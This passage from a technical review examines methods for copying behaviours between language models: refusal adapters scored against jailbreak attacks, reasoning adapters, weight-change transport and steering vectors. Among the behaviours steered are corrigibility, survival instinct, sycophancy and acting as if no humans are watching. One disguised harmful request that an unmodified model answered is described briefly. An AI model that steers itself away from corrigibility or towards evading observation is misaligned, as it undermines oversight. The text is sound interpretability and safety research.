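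| Recipient | Measure | Unmodified | Adapter trained on this model | Adapter copied from the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success | 36.85% | 28.55% | 20.40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless prompts refused | 1.36% | 2.26% | 4.52% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Attack success | 31.30% | 12.20% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Harmless prompts refused | 3.17% | 8.60% | 14.48% |

The 8B model did better on attack success with the adapter copied from the 3B model than with its own. However, an earlier checkpoint of its own adapter had reached 21.05%, which differs from the copied adapter's 20.40% by only 13 prompts out of 2,000. That difference could easily be chance. Picking the checkpoint with the best test score makes direct training look better than it is, so a fair comparison would fall somewhere between the results for the earlier and later checkpoints.

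The copy most likely succeeded because the 3B adapter was better than the 8B adapter to begin with. The 3B adapter cut attack success by 61% in the model it was made for, while the 8B adapter cut it by only 23% in its own. The 3B adapter lost some of its effect when moved to the 8B model, but it still cut attack success there by 45%.

In the other direction, direct training worked clearly better than copying. The adapter trained directly on the 3B model ended at 12.20% and reached 5.65% at its best checkpoint, compared with 16.4% for the copied adapter.

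### How much of the gain is general caution

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so refusals of harmless prompts matter as much as the attack success rate. With the copied adapter, the 3B model gave 48% fewer unsafe answers and stopped answering about 12% of the harmless prompts it had answered before. In the 8B model the figures were 45% and 3%. These refusals were not random, because random refusal would have removed the same fraction of harmful and harmless answers.

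The copies were less selective than adapters trained in place. Direct training of the 3B model removed 61% of unsafe answers and about 6% of harmless ones, while the copy removed fewer unsafe answers and twice the share of harmless ones. In the 8B model, the copy refused 10 of the 221 harmless prompts, the directly trained adapter refused 5 and the unmodified model refused 3. These counts are too small to be strong evidence, but the copy's lead in the 8B model may come partly from a more cautious setting. A better comparison would adjust the strength of both adapters until they refused the same number of harmless prompts, then compare attack success.

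The 8B adapter also behaved quite differently in the 3B model. It raised refusals of harmless prompts from 7 to 32 in the 3B model, compared with 3 to 5 in the 8B model, and its relative reduction in attack success was about twice as large. The transfer therefore reproduced the donor's behaviour poorly, even though the benchmark score improved. The 3B model became more reluctant to answer harmful requests, but its threshold for refusing differed from the 8B model's.

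A plausible explanation is that the converter loses information the adapter needs. DiReFT first measures the hidden state, and a copied adapter has to take that measurement through the converter. If the conversion lost everything the adapter needed, hP would be zero and the change would shrink to bW₂Q, which is the same for every prompt. The adapter would then act as a steering vector, pushing both harmful and harmless prompts towards refusal. If only some of the information were lost, the adapter's behaviour would fall between that of the original adapter and that of a steering vector.

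Some evidence suggests that conversion preserves such measurements poorly. In the probe test by Sudakov and colleagues, where chance is 0.5, the probe for wrong answers scored about 0.6 through Command-V's converters in every group of model pairs, compared with 0.66 to 0.69 through MATCHA. These averages include pairs from different model families, and detecting wrong answers is different from detecting harmful requests, so conversion between two Llama models might preserve more of what a refusal adapter measures.

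Some of the improvement may not come from refusals, since a garbled answer to a harmful request would probably also count as safe. The one sample that Wang and colleagues print is a coherent refusal. The unmodified 8B model answered a disguised request about a toxic chemical with a script for a cartoon chemistry lesson, while the model with the copied adapter refused in one sentence. The refusal experiment has no control that sends a random edit of matched length through the same converters. Such a control would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the recipient model.

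### Reasoning before answering

The second behaviour was working through a problem before giving the answer. (UNLOCK, from Balasubramanian and colleagues, also moves reasoning, but as a direction rather than a trained adapter.) The donors' adapters were trained on 2,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems from OpenMathReasoning. The tests were two tasks of 250 questions each from Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult questions for language models. The model has to evaluate an arithmetic expression with several steps in the first task, and work out who holds which object after a series of swaps among five people in the second.

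The prompts asked for the answer in a short, fixed JSON format, and an unmodified model often gave it immediately, without reasoning first. A model that reasons first has a large advantage on these tasks, which Wang and colleagues chose because earlier work had found that reasoning helps most on them.

On arithmetic, copied adapters improved every recipient tested. The largest reported gain, 50%, was in Qwen2.5 3B, and some copies did about as well as adapters trained directly on the recipient. Gains on the swapping task were smaller, partly because the unmodified Qwen models already reasoned some of the time. The recipients also wrote longer answers, as expected if they had started to reason. The comparison does not include a prompt that asks the model to reason first, a natural baseline that needs neither an adapter nor a converter.

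Copying the adapters had considerable side effects. In the worst case, 72 of 250 responses (28.8%) did not follow the requested format and were scored as wrong. Some answers became less fluent, especially those from the Qwen models, and others switched to a language other than the prompt's. In a few cases the model produced nothing useful. Adapters trained in place also caused format failures, so copying is not the only cause. Accuracy rose despite these failures, so the correctly formatted answers improved by more than the scores did.

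Three samples from Llama 3.1 8B, with the adapter from the 3B model, show the range. Asked for

(−1 + 2 + 9 × 5) − (−2 − 4 − 4 × −7),

the unmodified model answered 45 at once. With the copied adapter, it worked through the brackets in order and reached 76. The correct value is 24. The model had computed −4 × −7 = 28 and then, in the next step, used −28. Wang and colleagues present this as their example of successful transfer, and as an example of a changed habit it is one, but the arithmetic is no better than before.

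The second sample opens with the non-word "oganizming" and then gets its problem right. In the third, the model never recovers, and its whole output is the sentence "oganisms can't be computed in this environment." Both begin with the same malformed fragment. The model computes its first word from the edited state, so an error in the converted edit would show up in that word first.

Refusing and reasoning aloud suit this method because both depend heavily on how an answer begins, and the recipient can already do both. A model that starts with "I cannot" will usually go on to refuse, and one that starts with "let's solve the math problem step by step" will usually go on to reason. An edit that acts once, just before the first word, is therefore well placed to trigger either behaviour. It is much less clear that such an edit could give the recipient an ability it lacks.

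### What did not transfer

Wang and colleagues also tried adapters trained on commonsense questions and on a set of invented facts. These adapters improved the donors modestly and the recipients hardly at all. That fits the idea that the method transfers habits better than knowledge, but the test is weak because there was little improvement for the converter to transfer. An adapter that taught the donor many new facts would be a better test.

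Behaviours that depend on exact tokens also failed. Many reasoning datasets begin the reasoning with a special marker, and models that received an adapter trained on such data tended to produce confused or malformed text. Replacing the marker with ordinary words helped. Wang and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from a mismatch between the models' vocabularies, combined with the converter's approximation error. An approximate edit can still work for ordinary prose because many different words can begin a chain of reasoning, but the model can only produce the marker by choosing one exact token.

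Transfer also depended on how similar the models were. Weakened refusals sometimes transferred from one model family to another, but stronger refusals and reasoning transferred less well between dissimilar architectures. The detailed refusal figures all come from two Llama models, which were also among the best candidates for transfer overall. Smaller recipients were more likely to gain nothing or to collapse. Nobody can yet predict which pairs will work, so an experimenter has to try each pair and check the output.

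In their preprint's abstract, Wang and colleagues claim that Command-V "matches or exceeds the performance of direct finetuning" in its case studies, which these results don't quite support. In the abstract of the version presented at ICLR, they claim only that it "matches" direct finetuning. That wording is closer to the evidence, since the clearest case of Command-V exceeding finetuning was the 8B model's refusals, and that advantage nearly disappears against the best checkpoint. Even "matches" overstates the result for the 3B model, which let through more attacks and refused more harmless prompts with Command-V than with its own adapter. The experiments do show that a few seconds of linear algebra can recover a useful part of what hours of training would give, at least between related models.

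### Theseus moves a change in weights

Command-V needs an adapter that edits hidden states, but most finetuning changes weights. Adding one model's weight change to another works only if their weights have the same shapes, as they do in Llama 3.0 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Several methods avoid this restriction. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) aligns the weights of the two models and needs no prompts. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) trains an adapter on attention patterns that different models share, so it needs no converter. Theseus, the method in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026), looks for a weight change that has the same effect on the recipient's activations as the original had on the donor's.

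Take one weight matrix W in the donor. It turns the vectors that enter it, stacked as the rows of H_in, into the outputs H_out = H_in Wᵀ. Finetuning adds a difference τ to W, so the outputs change by H_in τᵀ. These changes have different lengths in the two models, which rules out comparing them directly. Rinaldi and colleagues compare a table of dot products instead:

G = (H_in τᵀ) H_outᵀ.

The entry of G in row i and column j is the dot product of the change at token i with the original output at token j. If the donor's change at one token is (3, 0) and its original output at another is (2, 5), the entry is 6. A wider recipient with a change of (0, 3, 0) and an original output of (5, 2, 1) at the same tokens also gives 6. For M tokens, G is an M × M matrix regardless of the model's width, so the recipient's τ can be chosen to bring its G as close as possible to the donor's.

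Plain least squares has a direct solution for this, built from pseudoinverses, and it has the familiar fault of amplifying directions in which the recordings barely vary. Theseus therefore allows only orthogonal maps between the two models. It fits one map, T_in, for the vectors entering the matrix and another, T_out, for its outputs. Each map has the form T = UVᵀ, like the orthogonal maps described earlier, and runs from the donor's space to the recipient's even if their widths differ. The recipient's weight change is then

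τ_R = T_outᵀ τ_D T_in.

(The formula in the paper puts the transpose on T_in instead of T_out, which does not fit the shapes it gives for the matrices.)

The toy profiles from earlier give T = [[0, 1, 0], [1, 0, 0]], which again matches the donor's first number with the recipient's second and its second with the recipient's first. If we use this map for both inputs and outputs, and finetuning made the donor add three times its second input to its first output, then after transport the recipient adds three times its first input to its second output.

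Orthogonal maps also preserve the overall size of the weight change if the recipient's layers are at least as wide as the donor's. If the recipient's layers are narrower, the map is a projection and drops part of the change.

Unlike Command-V, Theseus alters the recipient's weights, so the change applies to every token and no converter has to run afterwards. But it assumes that both models have the same number of layers. For one pair of image models, Rinaldi and colleagues got around this by stretching a 12-layer donor to 24 layers, inserting an averaged layer after each original one. The stretched donor's accuracy was only 8.5%, but the weight change taken from it raised the recipient's accuracy from 73.6% to 80.2%.

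Most of the evidence that the maps matter also comes from image classifiers. One recipient averaged 58.8% on eight datasets without any change. A donor's weight change raised this to 66.6% when the maps came from five batches of 32 images, while the pseudoinverse solution lowered it to 56.8%. A random weight change sent through the same maps gave 58.9%, which suggests that the gain comes from the content of the donor's change. The refusal experiment lacked this kind of control. Full finetuning reached 90.4%, so the transported change achieved about a quarter of its gain.

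It is less certain that matching G contributes anything. Rinaldi and colleagues argue that it does, because a variant that aligns inputs and outputs separately with orthogonal maps scored 64.2% in the same test, 2.4 points below Theseus. But the formulas they give for the two methods are identical, so the gap must come from some detail outside the formulas, perhaps whether the code subtracts the average activation before fitting. The orthogonal maps seem to account for most of Theseus's performance, and they might also prevent some of Command-V's collapses.

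### Theseus on language models

For language, Rinaldi and colleagues used T5, an older family of models from Google in which an encoder processes the input and a separate decoder writes the output. They finetuned the encoder of T5-3B on five tasks that mostly ask whether one sentence follows from another, and transported each change to the smaller T5-Large. With the encoder frozen, they then trained a simple classifier on its outputs. In a harder version of the test, they skipped this training and reused the classifier from the finetuned donor. The average accuracies were as follows:

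| Batches of data | T5-Large, new classifier | With the transported change, new classifier | With the transported change, donor's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57.9% | 79.9% | 53.0% |
| 50 | 76.8% | 84.1% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 81.9% | 85.8% | 58.8% |

With a new classifier, the transported change added 22 points when data were scarce and about 4 when they were more plentiful. Fully finetuned T5-Large reached 87.9%. The larger T5-3B without finetuning reached only 66.8% with 20 batches, so T5-Large must have gained something from the donor's training on the task. However, the new classifier learns from labelled examples of the same task, so it can use any helpful rearrangement of the encoder's outputs, even one that does not resemble the donor's.

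Reusing the donor's classifier tests that more strictly, because the recipient's outputs have to work with a classifier trained on the donor's outputs. The best average accuracy here was 58.8%, compared with 91.1% for full finetuning in this test and 42.4% for T5-Large with a random classifier, which is roughly chance. Accuracy rose from 32% to 65% on SNLI, which has three possible answers, but reached only 51% on RTE, which has two. Some of the gain over the random classifier may come from the donor's trained classifier rather than the transported change. Running that classifier on the unmodified T5-Large encoder would show how much.

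The recipient wrote text in only one test, which was summarising news articles. Rinaldi and colleagues finetuned Flan-T5 on this task and moved the change to T5-v1.1. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. The score rose from 0.105 to 0.144 in the best setting, which they report as a relative improvement of 36.5%. Full finetuning reached 0.282, so the change closed about a fifth of the gap. Doubling the strength of the change gave slightly lower scores, and quadrupling it made the recipient summarise worse than it had without the change.

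## Moving a steering vector from a small model to a larger one

A steering vector is simpler to move than an adapter or a weight change, because it needs only the converter from donor to recipient. If the donor can also be much smaller than the recipient, developers could save compute by searching for useful directions in the small model and applying them in the large one. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) gave a theoretical reason to expect this to work and tested it on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2.

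### One set of features behind both models

The hypothesis is that two models with the same tokenizer and training data have at least one pair of layers whose hidden states an affine map can connect. The map only has to hold approximately, and only for texts like the training data.

The derivation starts from features, which are properties of a text such as being in French or mentioning dogs. Suppose that both models learn the same features, and that each feature has a vector in one shared space. A text's position u in that space is the sum of its features' vectors, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. Each model then holds its own linear view of u, given by a matrix P, plus a constant b. With D for the donor and R for the recipient,

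h_D = uP_D + b_D

h_R = uP_R + b_R.

Solving the donor's equation for u gives u = (h_D − b_D)P_D†. Substituting this into the recipient's equation gives

h_R = h_D A + p, where A = P_D†P_R and p = b_R − b_D A.

The matrix A maps the donor's state back to the shared space and then into the recipient's space, and p corrects for the two constants.

Suppose each point u in the shared space has three numbers, (u₁, u₂, u₃). The donor's state is (u₁ + 1, u₂) and the recipient's is (u₂ + 5, 2u₁, u₃). Then A turns a donor state (x, y) into (y, 2x, 0), and p is (5, −2, 0). A text at u = (4, 1, 0) gives the donor the state (5, 1). A turns that into (1, 10, 0), and adding p gives (6, 8, 0), which is the recipient's state. A text at (4, 1, 7) also gives the donor (5, 1), but the recipient's state is (6, 8, 7). The map can't produce the 7 because the donor's state doesn't include u₃.

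The derivation is therefore exact only if the donor represents everything the recipient uses, which is unlikely when the donor is smaller. A hidden state has 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, so the output of an affine map from the small model to the large one is constant along at least 1,280 independent directions. A steering vector can still transfer if both models represent the behaviour it controls. The derivation also assumes that the same features are active with the same strength in both layers, which is a stronger condition than sharing a tokenizer and training data.

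Bello and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for direct evidence of shared features. These networks break hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers took one autoencoder for each Gemma model, both with 16,384 feature vectors, and fitted a linear map from the 9B model's vectors to the 2B model's. The total error was about 114, much lower than for random matrices, and they consider this strong evidence for their framework.

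The fit may be no evidence that the two tables are related. If every feature vector has length 1, as is common, the whole 2B table has length √16,384 = 128. Least squares with 3,584 columns can account for about 22% of the squared length of an unrelated table with 16,384 rows, which would leave an error of about 113. The random matrices could have had larger errors simply because their entries were larger. The fit also pairs the two lists row by row, but nothing makes separately trained autoencoders list their features in the same order.

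### The wider claim that models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that as networks improve, their representations become more alike, even across different architectures, training data and kinds of input, because they all model the same world. If they are right, copying behaviour between models should become easier as models improve, and the models should not need to share a tokenizer.

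Several later papers question the evidence that models' representations converge. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears with only one measure, the number of nearest neighbours two models share. Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that making a network wider or deeper can by itself raise its similarity scores. When they used shuffled data to correct for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Models still agreed on which items are close neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also measures shared relations and shared distances separately.

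*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody can judge the hypothesis without specifying what they compare and which differences they ignore. If they ignore every difference that an invertible linear map can remove, and there are no more inputs than dimensions, almost any two models will count as equivalent. Fitting a converter on 1,030 prompts has the same problem.

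Transferring a steering vector requires one affine map that works across the relevant prompts. Such a map may not exist even when points in the two models' activation spaces have the same neighbours, because one space can be bent in a way that no affine map can reproduce. A map can also exist when the neighbours differ, because an affine map can stretch a space so much that different points become neighbours. Evidence for or against convergence is therefore of little use in predicting whether a particular steering vector will transfer.

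### Why the offset drops out

A steering vector is a difference between two hidden states, so the offset p cancels. For donor states h₁ and h₂,

(h₁A + p) − (h₂A + p) = (h₁ − h₂)A.

Yet the formula that Bello and colleagues give for a converted steering vector is vA + p.

In the toy example, the donor vector (1, 0) should become (0, 2, 0), but adding p turns it into (5, 0, 0), which is at right angles to the correct direction. In a real model, the size of the error would depend on how long p is compared with vA. If p were much longer, every behaviour would get nearly the same converted vector, especially because Bello and colleagues rescale vectors to a standard length before using them. If their code follows the formula, their results may understate how well the method can work.

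*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses only the matrix to move a steering vector and derives a different rule for probes. A probe scores a hidden state by taking its dot product with a direction, so moving a probe means finding the direction in the recipient that gives the same scores. This requires the converter from recipient to donor. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is ten times as large in the recipient as in the donor, and the second is the same in both. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), but the probe direction (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1) to cancel the enlargement. The two rules agree only when the matrix is orthogonal.

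### From Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B

Bello and colleagues recorded both models on ten million tokens of general text, far too many for the converter to fit automatically. They trained the converter by gradient descent, which took around 200 minutes on one processor. They intended to pair layers at similar relative depths but used layer 20 in both models, which is about three quarters of the way through the 2B model's 26 layers and just under halfway through the 9B model's 42.

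For a first test, Bello and colleagues picked three features of the 2B model from an online catalogue: writing in capital letters, mentioning dogs and writing in French. They moved each one with two maps, one that converted the small model's hidden states and one that converted the autoencoder's feature strengths directly. They found that steering worked better with the second map, as they had predicted, since recovering features from a hidden state can lose information. The second map also had a lower error on new text, 5.44 compared with 5.94, although it has many more inputs. In the sample they print, the 9B model continues a sentence about confusion with "you're a dog-catcher in this neighborhood!"

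Their main measurements come from 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as narcissism, openness and believing that no humans are watching. They scored each question as the logit of the answer showing the trait minus the logit of the other answer. They steered the 9B model with its own vector and, separately, with the 2B model's vector, then correlated the two sets of scores across questions at each steering strength. The average correlation ranged from 0.728 for preferring immediate rewards to 0.981 for believing that no humans are watching.

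These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the questions have different scores before any steering. Suppose the unsteered model scores −3, 0 and 3 on three questions, its native vector adds 1 to each, and the converted vector does nothing. The correlation between the two sets of steered scores is still exactly 1. The squared differences between the scores are more informative. They averaged between 0.005 and 0.096, so the two vectors typically gave scores within about 0.3 of each other. But two vectors that both had almost no effect would also agree that closely. Ruling this out would require knowing how far the native vector moved the scores and how a control direction compared.

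### Aligning models through their output embeddings

A converter can also be fitted without running either model. A token's logit is the dot product of the final hidden state with a stored vector, the token's output embedding (or unembedding). Models that share a tokenizer have output embeddings for the same tokens, so these embeddings can serve as the paired data. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a least-squares map with no offset on the output embeddings of 100,000 tokens, then applied it to steering vectors. They call the method Emb2Emb.

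They first checked whether the models' embeddings resemble each other. For 20,000 tokens, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of tokens in each model, then correlated the resulting tables between models. The tables for output embeddings were highly correlated within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, even though the models differ in width, but not within Gemma 2.

Lee and colleagues explain why a map fitted on output embeddings could work in earlier layers. Adding a token's output embedding to the final hidden state raises that token's logit. Because layers only add to the residual stream, a push towards certain tokens at an earlier layer can still reach the output. Steering vectors often lie close to the embeddings of related words. When they moved a vector for short-sightedness from Llama 3 8B to the 3B model, the nearest tokens included "straightforward", "simpler" and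 "immediate". When they used a vector from a later layer and reversed it to promote patience, the nearest tokens included "Wait" and "waiting".

The main test took vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, corrigibility and hallucination from the 1B and 3B models and applied them to the 8B model. Each test question offers two answers, for example a million dollars today or a billion in a year. As the steering strength changed, the probability of the answer showing the behaviour usually followed a curve similar to the one for the 8B model's own vector. Another test subtracted toxicity vectors in GPT-2 models as they continued 1,199 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. In most cases, a vector from a model of another size reduced toxicity about as much as the model's own.

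Transfer between Llama models may be unusually easy. As Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) note in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Llama 3.2 1B learned partly by distillation from larger Llama models, which could make their representations more alike than if they had been trained separately. Emb2Emb also seems best suited to behaviours with a distinctive vocabulary. The output embeddings may not capture a direction that affects how a model plans an answer but doesn't favour particular words.

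The weak correlations in Gemma 2 are compatible with Bello and colleagues' results on the same family. Tables of cosine similarities match when two spaces differ by little more than a rotation, but an affine map can correct for stretching as well as rotation. A converter fitted on hidden states also doesn't require the embeddings to match.

### Concept vectors between model families

When researchers move a vector between model families, the two models no longer have to share a tokenizer. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested transfer of eleven concepts in both directions between each pair of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded activations at the last token of each text and fitted a least-squares map, without an offset, from one model's activations to the other's.

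In their main experiment, the converted vectors did as well as the recipient's own, but the method partly guaranteed this. They fitted each map on the same contrasting texts they used to compute the steering vector. When there are fewer texts than dimensions, the map can fit them exactly. It then converts the average difference between the donor's states into the average difference between the recipient's, which is the recipient's own steering vector. The results for the seven concepts whose vectors are average differences closely match this explanation. For survival instinct, Llama 2's probability of giving the matching answer was 60.00% with its own vector, 59.95% with Qwen2's and 59.97% with Llama 3.1's.

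A second experiment avoids the problem by fitting the map on texts about a different concept. The table compares some of the results. The first two rows give the average probability of the answer showing the trait, and the other rows give a rating from 0 to 10 of how strongly the written answers express the emotion.

| Recipient, donor and concept | Unsteered | Recipient's own vector | Map fitted on the same concept | Map fitted on another concept |
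|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 from Qwen2, survival instinct | 33.86% | 60.00% | 59.95% | 61.10% |
| Llama 2 from Qwen2, corrigibility | 63.80% | 91.20% | 91.36% | 73.58% |
| Llama 3.1 from Qwen2, happiness | 5.51 | 8.74 | 7.72 | 7.72 |
| Llama 3.1 from Llama 2, fear | 4.86 | 9.28 | 8.54 | 7.08 |
| Qwen2 from Llama 2, happiness | 3.82 | 7.04 | 7.32 | 3.88 |
| Qwen2 from Llama 3.1, fear | 3.20 | 6.26 | 9.20 | 3.36 |

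Some vectors kept their full effect and others lost nearly all of it. On the seven concepts with multiple-choice questions, answer probabilities still moved in the intended direction in 38 of 42 cases. Steering affected the models' written answers less reliably. Their average rating fell below the unsteered model's in 6 of 42 cases with a map fitted on the same concept, and in 16 with a map fitted on another concept. Most of these drops were small, so some may be noise, but the increase suggests that a map works better for some concepts than for others.

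The controls show that the map matters, but not how precise it must be. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 have hidden states of the same length, so Huang and colleagues could add one model's vector to the other without a map. In Llama 2, this lowered the probability of the corrigible answer from 63.80% to 56.01%. Vectors sent through a random matrix gave 47% and 50%. Across the seven concepts, most of these controls were near 50%, the level expected from guessing, so the random vectors may have been strong enough to disrupt the model.

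Armstrong and colleagues tested more families, mostly with a larger donor and a smaller recipient. They paired five donors, from Mistral 7B to Llama 3 70B, with four recipients of 1 to 3.8 billion parameters. Their intervention isn't a fixed steering vector. For each question the donor computes a hidden state, the converter translates it, and the recipient continues from a blend:

h' = (1 − α)h + αĥ.

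Here ĥ is the translated state, rescaled to the length of h. With α = 1 it replaces the recipient's state completely.

They fitted the converters with ridge regression and measured them by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average state. At three quarters of each model's depth, R² averaged 0.343 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 0.256 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The abstract gives higher figures of about 0.50 and 0.40. Shuffling the pairs lowered R² to −0.274 and −0.218, so the converters captured some real correspondence.

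Maps limited to rotation scored −0.557 and −1.290, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the models are not related by a rotation. The comparison favours ridge regression, which, unlike a rotation, can shrink an uncertain prediction towards the average. A rotation whose output varied as much as the target but was unrelated to it would score −1. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, but it compares directions that push a model towards particular words.

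Armstrong and colleagues measured the effect on behaviour using questions that the donor answered correctly and the recipient got wrong. The intervention corrected an average of 25.2% of these on TruthfulQA and 25.5% on GSM8K. However, for each pair they report the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths, which favours settings that did well by chance. They used the shuffled map as a control for the fit but not for the corrections, although almost any disturbance will turn some wrong answers into right ones. Their measure also leaves out questions that the recipient would have answered correctly without the intervention. On GSM8K, the intervention corrected no questions at strengths of 0.8 or above, so using so much of the donor's state seems to have stopped the recipient from doing arithmetic.

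Across the pairs, R² was almost uncorrelated with the correction rate (−0.07). This agrees with the earlier evidence that better reconstruction doesn't reliably lead to better transfer.

The converters also failed badly on kinds of question they were not fitted on. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA had an average R² of −3.83 on GSM8K, and maps fitted on GSM8K averaged −1.73 on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues take this to mean that the two kinds of reasoning occupy orthogonal parts of the hidden space. But a map that always predicted the correct average state would score about 0, even if it captured nothing else about mathematics. Scores as low as −3.83 probably mean that the predictions were off by a large, roughly constant amount, because mathematics problems have a different average state. This error would ruin a translated state but cancel out of a steering vector. Huang and colleagues' test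 with unrelated texts is therefore a better guide to how well vectors transfer, and its results were mixed but far from a complete failure.

*ExpertSteer* (2025) takes steering vectors from a specialised model and applies them in a general one. It aligns the two models' hidden states with autoencoders, then pairs layers by mutual information, which measures how much one layer's states reveal about the other's. It extracts the vectors with Recursive Feature Machines, a learning method that finds the directions most useful for a prediction, and adds them during generation. It outperformed the baselines in tests on three models and 15 benchmarks. Because autoencoders can learn nonlinear mappings, this result is weaker evidence that the models were already linearly related.

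### Shorter reasoning, from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters

Bello and colleagues left open how far apart in size two models can be before a linear map between them stops working. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested the largest gap so far, from Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3 235B. The behaviour being transferred was a reduction in self-checking. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and they often stop to check a result ("Wait, let me double-check that") without changing anything.

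Vitenko found the direction with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained to explain hidden states. One model reads a hidden state and describes it in words, including what text is likely to come next. The other reads the description and rebuilds the hidden state. At 35 points in one solution where the 1.7B model was about to express doubt, Vitenko replaced the prediction with one in which the solution simply continues. The rebuilt state changed slightly each time, and the average of these changes, scaled to length 1, is the steering vector N. During generation, VERS adds it at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens:

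h' = h + α‖h‖N.

With α = 1, the added vector is as long as the hidden state itself.

In the 1.7B model, the vector reduced the number of tokens generated on GSM8K by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Asking the model to solve problems concisely reduced tokens by 34.9% and had no clear effect on accuracy, so the vector has only a modest advantage over a prompt. It is useful for studying transfer because it is a single direction with an easily measured effect.

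To move N, Vitenko ran the models on the same text, used ridge regression to fit a map between layers at about 70% depth, and multiplied N by the map's matrix, leaving out its offset. The table gives the results on 400 questions from MATH and on 128 harder competition problems. "A3B" and "A22B" mean that a model uses only 3 billion or 22 billion of its parameters, respectively, for each token.

| | 1.7B (donor) | 8B | 30B-A3B | 235B-A22B |
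|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength α | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| MATH: tokens saved | 30.2% | 31.9% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| MATH: accuracy change (points) | −2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Competition: tokens saved | 14.1% | 11.1% | 11.6% | 22.5% |
| Competition: accuracy change (points) | −7.0 | −3.2 | −5.4 | −5.6 |

The savings on MATH are similar at every size partly because Vitenko tuned α for each model on separate questions, choosing the acceptable strength whose saving was closest to the donor's. The small accuracy losses on MATH are also not very informative, since the larger models answered at least 97.8% of the questions correctly without steering. All four models lost accuracy on the competition problems, perhaps because the vector also suppressed checks they needed, so the side effect seems to have transferred along with the behaviour.

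Unlike most of the experiments above, this one included random directions sent through the same maps. These directions made answers 6.6% longer in the 8B model and 7.2% longer in the 30B model, so neither the map nor the disturbance to the activations can explain the shorter answers from the steering vector.

The converted N saved more than steering vectors built in the larger models themselves. In the 8B model, it saved 31.9%, compared with 26.7% for a vector built there from the difference of means between ordinary states and states before "Wait". The two vectors were built by different methods, so this doesn't show that copying improves a vector. Comparing vectors built by the same method better measures how much is lost in conversion. A difference-of-means vector from the 1.7B model saved 22.0% after conversion to the 8B model, about four fifths of what the 8B model's own version saved.

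These models all belong to one family and share a tokenizer, so they come close to meeting the conditions that Bello and colleagues set. VERS shows that transfer can work between models of very different sizes when those conditions roughly hold.

Vitenko also tried using the small model's explainer on the larger models, which is harder because the conversion has to preserve a whole hidden state. One map converted each larger model's state into the 1.7B model's space, the explainer described the state in words and rebuilt it from that description, and a second map converted the result back. On ordinary web and chat text, this recovered 0.334 of the variance in the 8B model's states and 0.386 in the 30B model's, compared with 0.632 when the explainer was used on the 1.7B model's own states. Most of the loss came from the step through words, since the two maps alone recovered 0.584 for the 8B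 model and 0.686 for the 30B model.

The explanations also contained little that was specific to the larger model. Vitenko gave both models the same reasoning text and compared how likely each was to express doubt next. Differences in this likelihood correlated only weakly with differences between the explanations of the two models' states, with rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.19. The small model's explainer mostly described the text given to both models, and would be a poor way to predict what the larger model would do next.

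## Moving reasoning behaviour from one model to another

VERS makes a model that already reasons check itself less. Balasubramanian and colleagues attempted two bigger changes: making a model reason when it would otherwise answer at once, and giving an untuned model some of the mathematical ability that a related model had gained in post-training. Their method, UNLOCK, released in April 2026, moves fixed directions between models, as VERS does. They argue that it works because the recipient already has the ability and only needs help using it.

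### How UNLOCK works

UNLOCK needs two versions of the donor, one with the capability and one without. These can be one model under two prompts, or a post-trained model and its base model. Both versions process the same n questions. At each layer, UNLOCK computes a steering vector v as the mean difference between the states with the capability (h⁺) and those without it (h⁻) at the last token of the prompt. Balasubramanian and colleagues also tried the first principal component of the differences, the single direction that accounts for the most variation in them, and neither method did consistently better.

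The low-rank map described earlier, which keeps only the k largest directions of each model's states, then converts v into a direction m for the recipient. The researchers fit the map on states that both models produced without the capability, so it can't memorise the recipient's own steering vector, which it could do in the main experiment by Huang and colleagues.

Finally, UNLOCK adds m at every layer of the recipient and restores the state's original length:

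h' = (h + αm) × ‖h‖ ÷ ‖h + αm‖.

Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and αm is (5, 2). Their sum, (8, 6), has length 10, so UNLOCK halves it to (4, 3), which points in a new direction but has the same length as h. Without this rescaling, the additions would accumulate in the residual stream.

### Step-by-step reasoning

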